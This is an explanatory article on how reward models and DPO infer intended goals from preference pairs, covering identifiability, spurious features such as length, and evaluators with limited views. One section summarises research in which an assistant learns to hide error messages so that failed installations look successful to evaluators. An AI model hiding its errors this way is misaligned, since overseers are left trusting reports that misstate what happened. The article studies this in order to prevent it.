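# How reward models and preference data infer intended concepts from few examples

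## Preference pairs, reward models and the problem of ambiguous examples

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems towards goals that nobody can write down as a formula. People compare two outputs of a system and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any output, and the system then learns to produce outputs that score well. The method became widely known through ChatGPT. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between two other kinds of training that developers now give a language model, imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF covers much of what no program can check, such as tone, tact and the subtler kinds of helpfulness.

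A preference label records which of two outputs won, but not which qualities decided the choice or how much each of them counted. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this sample-level causal ambiguity. If the better answer was also the longer one, for example, a reward for quality and a reward for length both explain the choice. A few examples usually fit many rewards, and so does a large set if the same qualities occur together in every example.

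### From comparisons to a policy

A preference pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for the preferred one. The label can hold less information than the annotator gave. Some interfaces offer a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no tie. Lambert notes in the book's chapter on preference data that the developers reduced those eight points to a binary signal before they trained the reward model. Both responses may contain errors, but the pair can still be useful for training if one is less wrong.

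The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer on top. The network reads the prompt x and a response y, turns them into a long list of internal features, and the extra layer adds these up with learned weights into one number, r(x, y). To connect such numbers with people's choices, developers rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952:

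P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt does not change these probabilities.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the observed choices probable. For each pair, the loss is −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), which is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the winner's score is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

 

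The result of this training depends on which pairs people compared. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that if some score reproduces people's choice probabilities, a flexible enough model with unlimited data will match those probabilities on the kinds of pairs that occur in the data. The guarantee doesn't cover other kinds of pairs. If no score can reproduce the choices, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

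Developers then use the reward model to train the policy, the model that people will use. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model is reliable only on responses like those it has seen, so developers keep the policy near its starting point by subtracting a penalty from the score. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A smaller β lets the policy move further to raise its score. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for this kind of training, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for the first round of imitation, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

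Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalised objective has an exact solution: the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), where π_ref is the starting model. Turn that equation around and the reward becomes

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + a term that depends only on the prompt

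The last term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. This leaves a loss on the policy's own probabilities, which direct preference optimization (DPO) minimises on the preference pairs. The reward is implicit in how much more likely the policy makes a response than the starting model did. DPO fits the same reward differences as a separate reward model, so any ambiguity in the pairs remains.

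A demonstration, unlike a preference pair, is a single response that someone wants the model to produce, and the model learns to imitate it word by word. Rafailov and colleagues observe that people often find it easier to judge two responses than to write an expert one. Comparisons also show the model what to avoid. The contrast between responses matters most for resolving ambiguity. A demonstration that is accurate, long and confident doesn't show which of those qualities was intended, but a pair can isolate one of them if whoever chose it picked responses that match on the other two.

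### Three features and a handful of pairs

Inferring a reward from preference data raises three questions: which rewards the data exclude, what determines the choice among those that remain, and when a wrong choice becomes apparent. An example small enough to check by hand keeps these questions separate.

Suppose responses have three features: accuracy, length and confident tone. Let the reward be a weighted sum of these, with the weights in that order. Only score differences count, so a pair matters only through the winner's features minus the loser's. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) uses the same representation and, for a simple class of policies, reduces DPO to logistic regression on these difference vectors. It also separates intended features, which it calls "causal", from spurious ones. An intended feature is part of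 what makes a response good. A spurious feature goes with the preferred response in the training data, but people do not mean to reward it. In this example, accuracy is intended, while length and tone are spurious.

In the first pair, an accurate, long response beats an inaccurate, short one in the same tone, a difference of (1, 1, 0) in accuracy, length and confidence. In the second, an accurate, confident response beats an inaccurate, hesitant one of the same length, a difference of (1, 0, 1). The intended weights (1, 0, 0) put each winner ahead by 1, and so do the weights (0, 1, 1), which ignore accuracy. Both rewards give each observed choice a probability of 0.73 and therefore have the same loss, so repeating these two comparisons ten thousand times would not distinguish them.

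In a third pair, a short, hesitant, accurate response beats a long, confident, inaccurate one, so the difference is (1, −1, −1). The weights (0, 1, 1) now score the rejected response 2 higher and give the observed choice a probability of only 0.12. The three pairs' differences add up to (3, 0, 0) because length and tone cancel, so any reward that ranks all three pairs correctly must give accuracy a positive weight.

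The reward model may also give positive weight to other features. The weights (1, 0.4, 0.4), for example, rank all three pairs correctly too. Ruling them out requires a different kind of example, such as a tie between two responses that differ only in length. Bradley–Terry predicts an even split only when the scores are equal, so the tie forces the length weight to zero. The tone weight can still vary because no example has isolated tone.

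| Weights (accuracy, length, tone) | Pair 1 (1, 1, 0) | Pair 2 (1, 0, 1) | Pair 3 (1, −1, −1) | Tie (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), intended | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| (1, 0.4, 0.4) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| (1, 0, 0.4) | 1 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each entry is a score difference. The first three columns need a positive number and the last needs a zero.

One label per pair gives only these inequalities. If thousands of annotators judged each of the three pairs, and their choices followed Bradley–Terry, the proportions would determine all three weights. This is a question of identifiability, which concerns what could be learned from unlimited data of a given kind. A learner with few examples is far from that limit.

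The choice then depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to favour some explanations of the examples over others. If we train on only the first two pairs with ordinary gradient descent, starting with all weights at zero, each step adds a little of both difference vectors, so the weights grow in the proportions (2, 1, 1). Accuracy gets twice the weight of length or tone. This reward scores the two responses in the third pair exactly equally. This blend of features came from the training procedure, since nothing in the two examples favoured it over pure accuracy. A large network has its own biases, and its internal features are far less tidy than these three.

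A wrong choice of weights can stay hidden for a long time. The weights (1, 0.4, 0.4) pass any test made of pairs like the first three, but they fail when length and confidence favor the inaccurate response more strongly. For example, an inaccurate response that is two units longer and one unit more confident beats an accurate one by 0.2. Moya and colleagues make the general point that weight on a spurious feature does no harm while that feature stays correlated with quality as it was in training. It does harm under distribution shift, a change between training and use in which situations occur and which features occur together.

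Training a policy on the reward can itself cause the shift, because padding is easy and three extra units of length add 1.2 to the reward, more than accuracy does. With the cruder weights (0, 1, 1) and β = 1, the best policy multiplies the odds of a long, confident response over a short, hesitant one by about 7.4, whether or not either is accurate. At β = 0.5, the factor is about 55.

The same thing happened with a simulated robot learning to feed a patient. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on 52,326 preference pairs, and it ranked 97.6% of unseen test pairs correctly. In most of the recorded attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between their positions tracked the distance between them. The model learned the signed difference, which scores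 a spoon behind the patient's head higher than one at the mouth. A policy trained on this reward succeeded in 60% of attempts, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward. Yet the learned reward scored the worse policy more than twice as high as the better one. Tien and colleagues call this reward misidentification. They chose their three simulated tasks because the problem occurs in them, so the result doesn't show how common it is. It does show that high accuracy on held-out pairs is weak evidence that a model has learned the right reward, since those pairs share the coincidences of the training set.

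### Ambiguous data and wrong labels

The labels in the feeding experiment came from the true reward, and in the three-feature example a reward based on accuracy alone fits every pair. In both cases the intended reward fits the data, but so do other rewards. Wrong labels are a different problem because they misrepresent what people want. The intended reward then fits the data badly, and more data of the same kind makes the problem worse.

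If annotators always pick the longer of two equally accurate responses, the dataset records a win, (0, 1, 0), where there should be a tie. The intended weights give that choice a probability of one half, the weights (1, 0.4, 0.4) give it 0.60, and a larger length weight gives it a higher probability still. With enough such pairs, a learner would estimate the annotators' preference for length very precisely.

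*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses how such labels can arise when evaluators see only part of what happened. In its example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. Two installations fail, but only one shows an error, and an evaluator who assumes a clean log means success prefers the other. When evaluators see everything and choose as Bradley–Terry predicts, comparisons determine the value of each course of behaviour up to a constant. When they see only part of it, even unlimited comparisons can teach the system how good the behaviour looks rather than how good it is.

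Inattention can do similar damage. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models annotators who fall back on defaults, such as preferring a familiar format or a concise answer, when they do not look closely. These defaults can reverse the ranking the same people would give on reflection. A consistent default also fits the Bradley–Terry formula well, so a good fit does not rule out the problem. Other known biases that Lambert lists include favouring responses that flatter the user's opinions and letting a response's opening sway the judgement of the whole.

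In real data, the two faults are hard to tell apart. If longer responses win 60% of the time, they may have been more accurate, annotators may have liked length for its own sake, or users may have wanted detail, which would make length partly intended. The win rate alone can't distinguish between these explanations. Moya and colleagues also blur the two faults. They assume that people's preferences do not change when only the spurious features change, yet they list annotators who prefer longer responses of equal quality among the sources of spurious correlation. Under their assumption, the correlation with length is an accident of which pairs were compared, but with such annotators it reflects a bias in the labels. New comparisons that separate length from accuracy will help with the first fault, while the second requires fixing the labelling.

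A label can also be right for a bad reason. Wang and colleagues tested language models that write a critique of two responses and then name the better one. Between 20% and 30% of the correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, even from leading models of 2025. The true share may be lower, because the researchers judged a critique sound only if it resembled a human annotator's, so a valid reason the annotator had not mentioned would have been marked as flawed. But a model choosing between two answers will often be right by luck or by using a shortcut, and training on the verdict alone rewards it in both cases.

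### What different kinds of evidence can show

Proofs can show what a learner could infer from unlimited comparisons or demonstrations, and why a correlated feature gains weight, but they rely on assumptions about people and learners that real training meets only roughly. In experiments with a planted spurious feature, researchers know the right answer, so they can measure how far the learned reward departs from it, but not how often such features occur in ordinary data. Studies that give people and models a handful of examples test inductive bias most directly, though mostly on small, artificial tasks. Researchers can isolate the starting model's contribution by training reward models on the same data from different starting models.

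Analyses of real preference datasets show which features are associated with preferred responses, but not whether any model learned to reward those features. Tests of finished reward models show what they reward, though the cause could be the pairs, the labels or the starting model. Trials of remedies give more direct evidence about cause, because researchers change the examples or the training, hold the rest fixed and check whether the reward changes.

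## Mathematical limits on what comparisons and demonstrations reveal

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain an expert's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all rewards for which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large and includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal when no action earns anything. Ng and Russell therefore added a rule that picks a reward that separates the expert's policy as much as possible from worse ones. The rule excludes the zero reward, but no number of demonstrations could confirm that it picks the right one of the others.

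Later methods often assume a noisy demonstrator, who takes better actions more often but not always. The frequency of each action then reflects how good it is, and the zero reward fits only someone who acts at random. But these frequencies still don't fully determine the rewards. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which connects the problem to older work in econometrics, explains why by counting unknowns. Ten states with four actions each have 40 unknown rewards. The probabilities of the four actions in a state must add up to one, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers. The other ten must come from assumptions, and the model fits the behaviour perfectly even if those assumptions are wrong.

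A reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes each action fits any noisy behaviour exactly. Suppose a driver takes the bridge nine times in ten and the tunnel otherwise. The reward is then −0.1 for the bridge and −2.3 for the tunnel, which reproduces the driver's habits but contains no information about the reason for them. If roadworks make the bridge slow, the reward is still higher for the bridge.

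### Changes to a reward that leave the data the same

A reward is partially identifiable when several candidates remain even after unlimited data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out which candidates remain for each common kind of data. They asked which changes to the reward would leave the data unchanged, and which of those would also leave the best policy unchanged. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the remaining candidates lead to the same result.

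In this setting, an agent moves through states by taking actions and collects a reward at each step. A trajectory is one complete run. Its return is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For a language model, a trajectory could be a conversation or a single response.

The best-known harmless change is potential shaping. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ by taking action a:

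R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These additions cancel along a trajectory because each step subtracts what the previous step added. Only −Φ of the starting state remains, which the agent doesn't control. Potential shaping can therefore change the reward of nearly every step without changing the best policy.

Rewards can also shift between the possible outcomes of one action without changing an agent's behaviour. If an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal chance, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of 10 and −8, so an agent that maximises expected return behaves identically under both. Demonstrations therefore can't separate these two rewards, but comparisons can, because a person can look at both outcomes and choose between them. Simpler changes also leave behaviour the same, such as multiplying every reward by the same positive number or altering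 the reward for steps that never occur.

| Unlimited data of this kind | Changes to the reward that leave the data the same | Do the data settle the best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Runs by an optimal demonstrator who takes every optimal action some of the time | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states visited | Yes, for the states visited |
| Runs by a noisy demonstrator | Potential shaping, shifts between outcomes, changes to unreachable steps | Yes |
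| Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, changes to unreachable steps | Yes |
| Bradley–Terry comparisons of all fragments of trajectories | Changes to impossible steps only | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of whole trajectories | At least those for Bradley–Terry comparisons of whole trajectories, plus rescaling | Not always |

The condition on the optimal demonstrator rules out the zero reward in most cases. A zero reward would make all actions equally good, and such a demonstrator would then sometimes take each of them, so an action that never appears must be worse.

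The table assumes that the agent will act in the environment where the data came from. If action outcomes change to 10% A and 90% B, rewards of 1 and 1 still average 1, but rewards of 10 and −8 now average −6.2. Skalse and colleagues proved that if rewards may depend on a step's outcome, and the data do not rule out such shifts of reward between outcomes, then the data place no limit on an action's expected reward once the odds of its outcomes change.

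### When comparisons settle the best policy

Comparisons do better under ideal conditions. Suppose a person judges every pair of possible trajectories many times, and chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their returns. Lang and colleagues restate what follows from the theorems of Skalse and colleagues: the choice probabilities determine the return of every trajectory up to one additive constant. The proof inverts the formula. If the person prefers A to B with probability p, then

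G(A) − G(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

where G is the return. Set one trajectory's return to zero and the rest follow. A policy's value is its average return, so an unknown constant raises the value of every policy equally and the best policy stays the same. The rewards of individual steps may remain ambiguous, but that doesn't matter here.

The formula also assumes a known level of noise. If people might be twice as consistent as assumed, the returns are uncertain by a factor of two. Scaling the returns doesn't change which policy has the highest return, but RLHF usually also penalizes a policy for moving away from its starting point, and doubling the reward has the same effect as halving that penalty.

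Estimating a separate noise level for each response adds to the ambiguity. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that comparisons then cannot determine the common scale of rewards and noise. To fix this, it proposes adding labels on single responses that record whether each one clears two fixed quality thresholds.

### Noiseless labels and tasks of varying length

The positive result depends on mistakes in the labels, because how often people choose the worse option is the only evidence of how much worse it is. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. The safe action earns 0. The risky action wins or loses with equal chance, and a loss earns −10. If a win earns 11, the risky action averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but if a win earns 9, it averages −0.5 and is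 the worse one. A person who never makes a mistake ranks the outcomes as win, safe, loss in both cases, so even unlimited labels of this kind can't show whether the agent should take the risk.

A learner could use Bradley–Terry noise to tell the two cases apart, but the difference would be very small. The person would choose the safe outcome over the win in about one in 60,000 comparisons if a win earns 11, and about one in 8,100 if it earns 9. The learner would need tens of thousands of labels for this one pair, and a misclick rate of one in a thousand would hide the difference. It would be much easier to ask people to choose between the safe action and the gamble itself. Skalse and colleagues proved that preferences between such gambles determine the best policy without relying on noise.

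Comparisons between clips of equal length also can't reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, because it changes both totals by the same amount. In tasks that can end early, that constant can change the best behavior. For example, an agent in a maze might get −1 point per step until it finds the exit. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, the agent gets +1 per step and does best by never leaving. But two five-step clips inside the maze have equal totals under either reward, so both rewards predict an even split in preferences.

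This is consistent with the positive result, which assumes that people also compare complete runs of different lengths. A choice between a three-step escape and a ten-step escape would show whether the reward for each step is negative or positive. The datasets that Knox and colleagues analyse contain only pairs of equal length. In their maze-like tasks, learning from such pairs failed catastrophically without a workaround, with both simulated and human preferences.

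People may not judge clips by their total reward. If one clip moves towards the exit and another moves away, but both have the same total reward, most people would probably prefer the one that makes progress. Knox and colleagues therefore model choices by regret, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones available. They proved that regret-based choices determine the set of best policies, whether or not the choices are noisy. Regret also predicted the choices of people recruited online better than total reward did. But the regret model assumes that evaluators can recognise the best action, which is least plausible on tasks where they need the most help.

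### Evaluators who miss or misread what happened

An evaluator who sees only a log may reward an assistant for hiding its errors. Lang and colleagues asked whether a learner could correct for this if it knew exactly what the evaluator believed. In their software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. The evaluator can therefore judge only the average return of the two cases, weighted by how likely each one seems. If both seem equally likely, a return of 5 for each case fits the evaluator's choices just as well as a return of 0 without suppression and 10 with it. A learner that infers the second pair of returns will suppress errors, even though its model of the evaluator is correct.

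Let B be a matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each trajectory, and let G be the vector of the trajectories' returns. The evaluator's choices depend on G only through B·G, so adding a change G′ to the returns leaves every choice the same if B·G′ = 0. The remaining ambiguity consists of the changes that satisfy this equation and that some reward function could produce. The second requirement can remove the ambiguity completely, as it does in an example where the assistant chooses between short and verbose logs.

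Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations. A learner that accounted for the evaluator's limited view found the best policy in three of them, while one that ignored this limit found it in none. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the theory had left some ambiguity in that case. They also proved that when no ambiguity remains, a small error in describing the evaluator's beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred returns.

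Evaluators can also see everything and still misunderstand it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe each item by the strength of its features, and distinguish the true strengths from those the evaluator believes the item has. They assume that the evaluator scores each item directly and that the learner knows the beliefs behind each score. The ambiguity disappears if the true feature list of every possible item is a weighted sum of the feature lists the evaluator believed items had. When nothing else restricts the weights, this condition is also necessary.

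One example uses four features of computer code: security vulnerability, syntax error, simplicity and validity. An evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the evaluator believes none of the four is vulnerable, the scores contain no information about that feature, and a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits them perfectly. Adding a fifth piece of code whose vulnerability the evaluator does notice determines the weights of all four features, even though the earlier mistake remains in the data. This works only if the learner accounts for that mistake. If it treated the evaluator as having seen the flaw, it would infer from the original four scores that vulnerabilities have a weight of exactly zero.

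*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* proves that a learner can't work out the evaluator's habits from the same comparisons without further assumptions. For any reward, some set of default habits combines with it to produce exactly the observed choice probabilities. More labels of the same kind, a larger network or a prior over rewards can't recover the considered preference on their own. The learner needs some restriction that separates what people value from what they do when they aren't paying attention.

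### Varied tasks and cautious choices

Demonstrations of new tasks can rule out candidate reward functions that repeated demonstrations of one task cannot. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that a person has the same underlying values in every task, while each task adds its own known reward. For example, a driver might always care about courtesy, whether parking or changing lanes.

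If the agent can design the tasks, it can find the person's values by binary search. In each state, the person either stays or moves to a reference state with value zero, and the agent adds a known bonus or penalty for staying. If the person stays, the state's value plus this adjustment must be at least zero. The agent then changes the adjustment to test the middle of the remaining range and asks for another demonstration. Each demonstration halves the range for every state at once. If values lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations locate them all to within 0.01, however many states there are. The method requires the person to act optimally even in very artificial tasks.

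An agent that can't choose its tasks has a weaker guarantee. It acts on the centre of the set of remaining candidates. Whenever the person finds its behaviour clearly worse than their own, they give a demonstration, which rules out the candidates on one side of that centre. Amin and colleagues proved that the number of corrections grows no faster than d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of features and ε is the loss the person tolerates. With ten features and a tolerance of 0.1, their explicit bound is about 1,065 corrections. The agent may still never learn the person's values, because if the same task keeps coming back, it can act correctly each time by copying the first demonstration.

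Varied data helps identify a reward only if it changes what the options have in common. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2021 proof that observing a noisy demonstrator in two environments is enough to determine the demonstrator's reward up to a constant, if the same actions have sufficiently different consequences in each.

When no further data are available, the learner can choose by considering every reward that fits the data it has. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that most methods pick one of these rewards arbitrarily and treat it as the true one. The paper proposes choosing the option whose worst loss across all of these rewards is smallest. That worst loss also measures how little the data reveal for the purpose at hand.

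One test of this used a simulated person, Alice, and estimated how strongly she prefers one policy to another. The true value was 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the reward functions still consistent with her feedback implied values from −0.62 to 1.02. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an estimate from an arbitrary one of these reward functions could be wrong by about 1.64. The range includes both negative and positive values, so the feedback hadn't yet established which policy Alice preferred. The 0.82 bound also holds only if the true reward function is among those remaining, and a single wrong label can eliminate it.

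### From unlimited data to a few pairs

Skalse and colleagues left open how much a dataset of a given size reveals, but geometry gives part of the answer for a reward that is linear in d features. Let w be the list of weights and x the winner's features minus the loser's. From one label, the learner infers that w·x is positive, which rules out half of the possible weights. The weights consistent with every label form a cone, which no finite number of labels can narrow to a single direction. If many people judge each pair, the proportion p who prefer the winner gives the equation w·x = log(p / (1 − p)), and d pairs with linearly independent feature differences determine every weight.

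Neither kind of label gives any information about a direction in which no pair differs. Another of Lang and Forré's examples makes this easy to see. A child scores four stories for which the strengths of rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons are known:

| Story | Features | Score | Score under the weights (1, 5, 4, −7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0, 1) | −3 | −6 |
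| 2 | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 | −2 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | −3 |
| 4 | (0, 3, 0, 2) | 4 | 1 |

The four scores determine the weights (−2, 2, 1, −1), so this child dislikes rule-breaking. If the child had only compared the stories, the weights (1, 5, 4, −7) would fit equally well. They lower every score by exactly 3 and so predict the same choices, but they give rule-breaking a positive weight. The two sets of weights differ by three times (1, 1, 1, −2), which gives all four stories the same score, so even unlimited comparisons among these stories could not rule out either set.

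The same algebra can test whether the training pairs cover a new pair. If the new pair has difference z, choice proportions determine the predicted preference only if z is a weighted sum of the differences in the training pairs. With one label per pair, the labels guarantee the ranking only under a stricter condition, that z is a sum of positive multiples of the winner-minus-loser differences. A pair of stories that differ only in rule-breaking fails both tests.

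Comparisons can leave many of a large reward model's weights undetermined. If the features are held fixed, 100 training pairs give no information about at least 3,900 independent directions in a final layer with 4,000 features. They give little information about directions in which the pairs differ only slightly. When choices are close to even and the other weights are already known, estimating one weight with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 400 labels if the pairs differ by 1 in that feature, and about 40,000 if they differ by 0.1. Amin and colleagues measure this effect with a diversity score, which is based on how much the available options vary in the direction where they vary least. Their bound on the error in the weights is inversely proportional to this score.

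The theorems about unlimited data avoid this problem by assuming comparisons between all possible trajectories, but a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 10^94 sequences of twenty fragments. Even a short, fixed list of items needs the right comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical condition for estimating Bradley–Terry scores without shared features. If an arrow runs from the winner to the loser of every comparison, it must be possible to follow the arrows from any item to any other. Otherwise, if one group of items always beats the rest, its estimated lead grows without limit, and if two groups are never compared, the gap between them is arbitrary.

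A dataset with two responses per prompt and one label per pair fails this condition at every prompt. Applying what the reward model learns from one prompt to another requires assuming that the same features matter in both. This assumption is often reasonable, but it's hard to check where comparisons are missing. For example, if people compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, their choices don't show how much a good poem is worth relative to a good program. A large dataset can have such gaps too, as the simulated feeding robot's did for positions behind the patient's head.

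## Theory of why correlated features receive weight

Training can give weight to the wrong feature even when the data is enough to distinguish it from the right one. Moya and colleagues prove that if accurate responses tend to be longer, DPO almost always gives length some weight, even when many pairs compare a short, accurate response with a long, inaccurate one. More data from the same source does not remove that weight. The proof is a few lines of algebra, which also show the cases it doesn't cover.

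### Where training settles

The proof assumes a log-linear policy, which gives response y to prompt x a probability proportional to exp(θ·φ(x, y)), where φ lists the response's features and θ their weights. Training changes only the weights. Let w be the change in the weights since the start of training, and let Δ be the winner's features minus the loser's. DPO's loss on a pair is then −log σ(β w·Δ), where β w·Δ is the margin, the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. A separate linear reward model is the special case where β = 1 and the starting weights are zero, so the result covers both methods.

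Each pair moves the weights in the direction Δ by an amount proportional to 1 − σ(β w·Δ), the probability the model assigns to the wrong choice. This probability starts at one half for every pair, so the average update initially points along μ, the mean of Δ. Any feature that is higher on average in winners than in losers therefore gains weight from the first step, whether or not it is the reason they won.

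As the margins grow, the push weakens. For a small margin z, 1 − σ(z) is close to 1/2 − z/4, and the gradient of the average loss becomes

−(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σw

where Σ is the second-moment matrix. Each of its entries is the average product of the differences in two features. Training settles where the gradient is zero:

Σw = (2/β) μ

The approximation to the logistic function is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. At larger margins, the formula gives weights that are too small. Moya and colleagues corrected this in their simulations by multiplying all the weights by the same factor, which leaves the ratio of spurious to intended weight unchanged.

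Swapping winner and loser reverses the sign of every entry of Δ, so the products in Σ don't change. The matrix Σ therefore depends only on which pairs people compared, and the labels enter the equation only through μ.

### Two features worked by hand

Keep accuracy as the intended feature and length as the spurious one, and scale both so that the mean squared difference is 1. Let ρ be the average product of the two differences, which is their ordinary correlation if the responses in each pair come in random order. Winners lead by m_c in accuracy and by m_s in length, on average. The approximation needs small leads, so count them in tenths: m_c = 1 means an average lead of 0.1. Without the constant 2/β, the solution is

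w_c = (m_c − ρ m_s) / (1 − ρ²)

w_s = (m_s − ρ m_c) / (1 − ρ²)

With ρ = 0.5, m_c = 1 and m_s = 0.8, accuracy gets a weight of 0.8 and length a weight of 0.4. Winners lead by 1 in accuracy, which would make them longer by 0.5 through the correlation alone. They are longer by 0.8, and dividing the remaining 0.3 by 1 − ρ² = 0.75 gives the weight of 0.4 on length.

Under Moya and colleagues' Theorem 4.1, a spurious feature can get weight through two channels. Mean spurious bias occurs when winners lead in the spurious feature on average (m_s ≠ 0). Correlation leakage occurs when the spurious feature varies with the intended one (ρ ≠ 0). If either condition holds, the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero. In the example, the mean-bias term is 0.8/0.75, or 1.07, and the leakage term is −0.5/0.75, or −0.67.

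When the correlation is positive, this term lowers the weight on length, although the word "leakage" suggests that credit for accuracy spills over to length. If winners and losers had the same average length (m_s = 0), the weights would be 1.33 on accuracy and −0.67 on length. The reward would penalise length because the winners, being more accurate, would be expected to be longer but were not.

"Generically" excludes cases where the two terms cancel exactly. In the two-feature example, these are the cases with m_s = ρ m_c, which have zero volume among all possible values of m_c, m_s and ρ. They may still be common in practice, because the way people label pairs could produce exactly this equality.

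### Error that more data does not remove

In the example, distribution shift can lower the average margin. During training the margin is 1.12, with 0.8 × 1 from accuracy and 0.4 × 0.8 from length. If winners and losers have the same average length in deployment, the margin falls to 0.8, and differences in length add noise to individual choices. If losers are longer by 0.8 on average, the margin falls to 0.48. A reward fitted to accuracy alone would have a margin of 1 in all three cases.

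Theorem 5.3 separates this kind of error from the error due to limited data. Let J(w) be the average log-probability that weights w give to the correct choices in deployment. Let w* be the best weights for deployment, w_train the weights that unlimited training data would produce, and ŵ the weights learned from n pairs. Then

J(w*) − J(ŵ) = [J(w*) − J(w_train)] + [J(w_train) − J(ŵ)]

The first bracket is the shift term, which does not involve n. The second is the estimation term. The theorem bounds it by GΓ + κΓ²/2, where G measures how strongly the deployment data would push against w_train and κ limits how much more the features vary in deployment than in training. The amount of data enters through

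Γ = 2β √(2(d + log(1/δ)) / n) + B√λ

In this bound, d is the number of features, δ is the chance that the bound fails, B is a limit on the size of the weights, and λ is a penalty on that size. With ten features, β = 1 and δ = 0.05, the part that depends on n is about 0.10 for 10,000 pairs and 0.01 for a million. Adding more pairs doesn't reduce the shift term, but changing the mix of training pairs can, so Moya and colleagues propose adding ties.

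The split is simple arithmetic and would hold for any learner. It doesn't establish whether w_train contains a spurious weight, so that part of the argument rests on Theorem 4.1. The shift term can overstate the harm. If both the correlation and the winners' lead in length reverse in deployment, the best weights there are 0.8 and −0.4. The shift term then compares the trained reward with one that penalises length rather than one that ignores it.

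### Correct labels and unlimited data

*Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better* (Thornley, Semendinger and Moya, 2026), a post about the paper, states the result more strongly. It says that training gives spurious features nonzero weight even if labels never point the wrong way, data are unlimited and no combination of spurious features correlates perfectly with the intended ones. A follow-up paper, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), assumes that preferences depend only on the intended features and repeats that more data cannot remove the reliance on spurious ones.

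The two-feature case provides a test. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with a weight v on accuracy and none on length. Take a pair in random order, with differences D_c in accuracy and D_s in length. For small differences in reward, the first response wins with probability 1/2 + vD_c/4 and loses with probability 1/2 − vD_c/4. The winner's expected lead in length is D_s times the gap between these probabilities, or vD_c D_s/2, and its expected lead in accuracy is vD_c²/2. Averaged over all pairs, these come to

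m_c = v/2 and m_s = ρv/2

So m_s = ρ m_c, and the weight on length is exactly zero. In the example, the lead in length with such annotators would have been 0.5, not 0.8.

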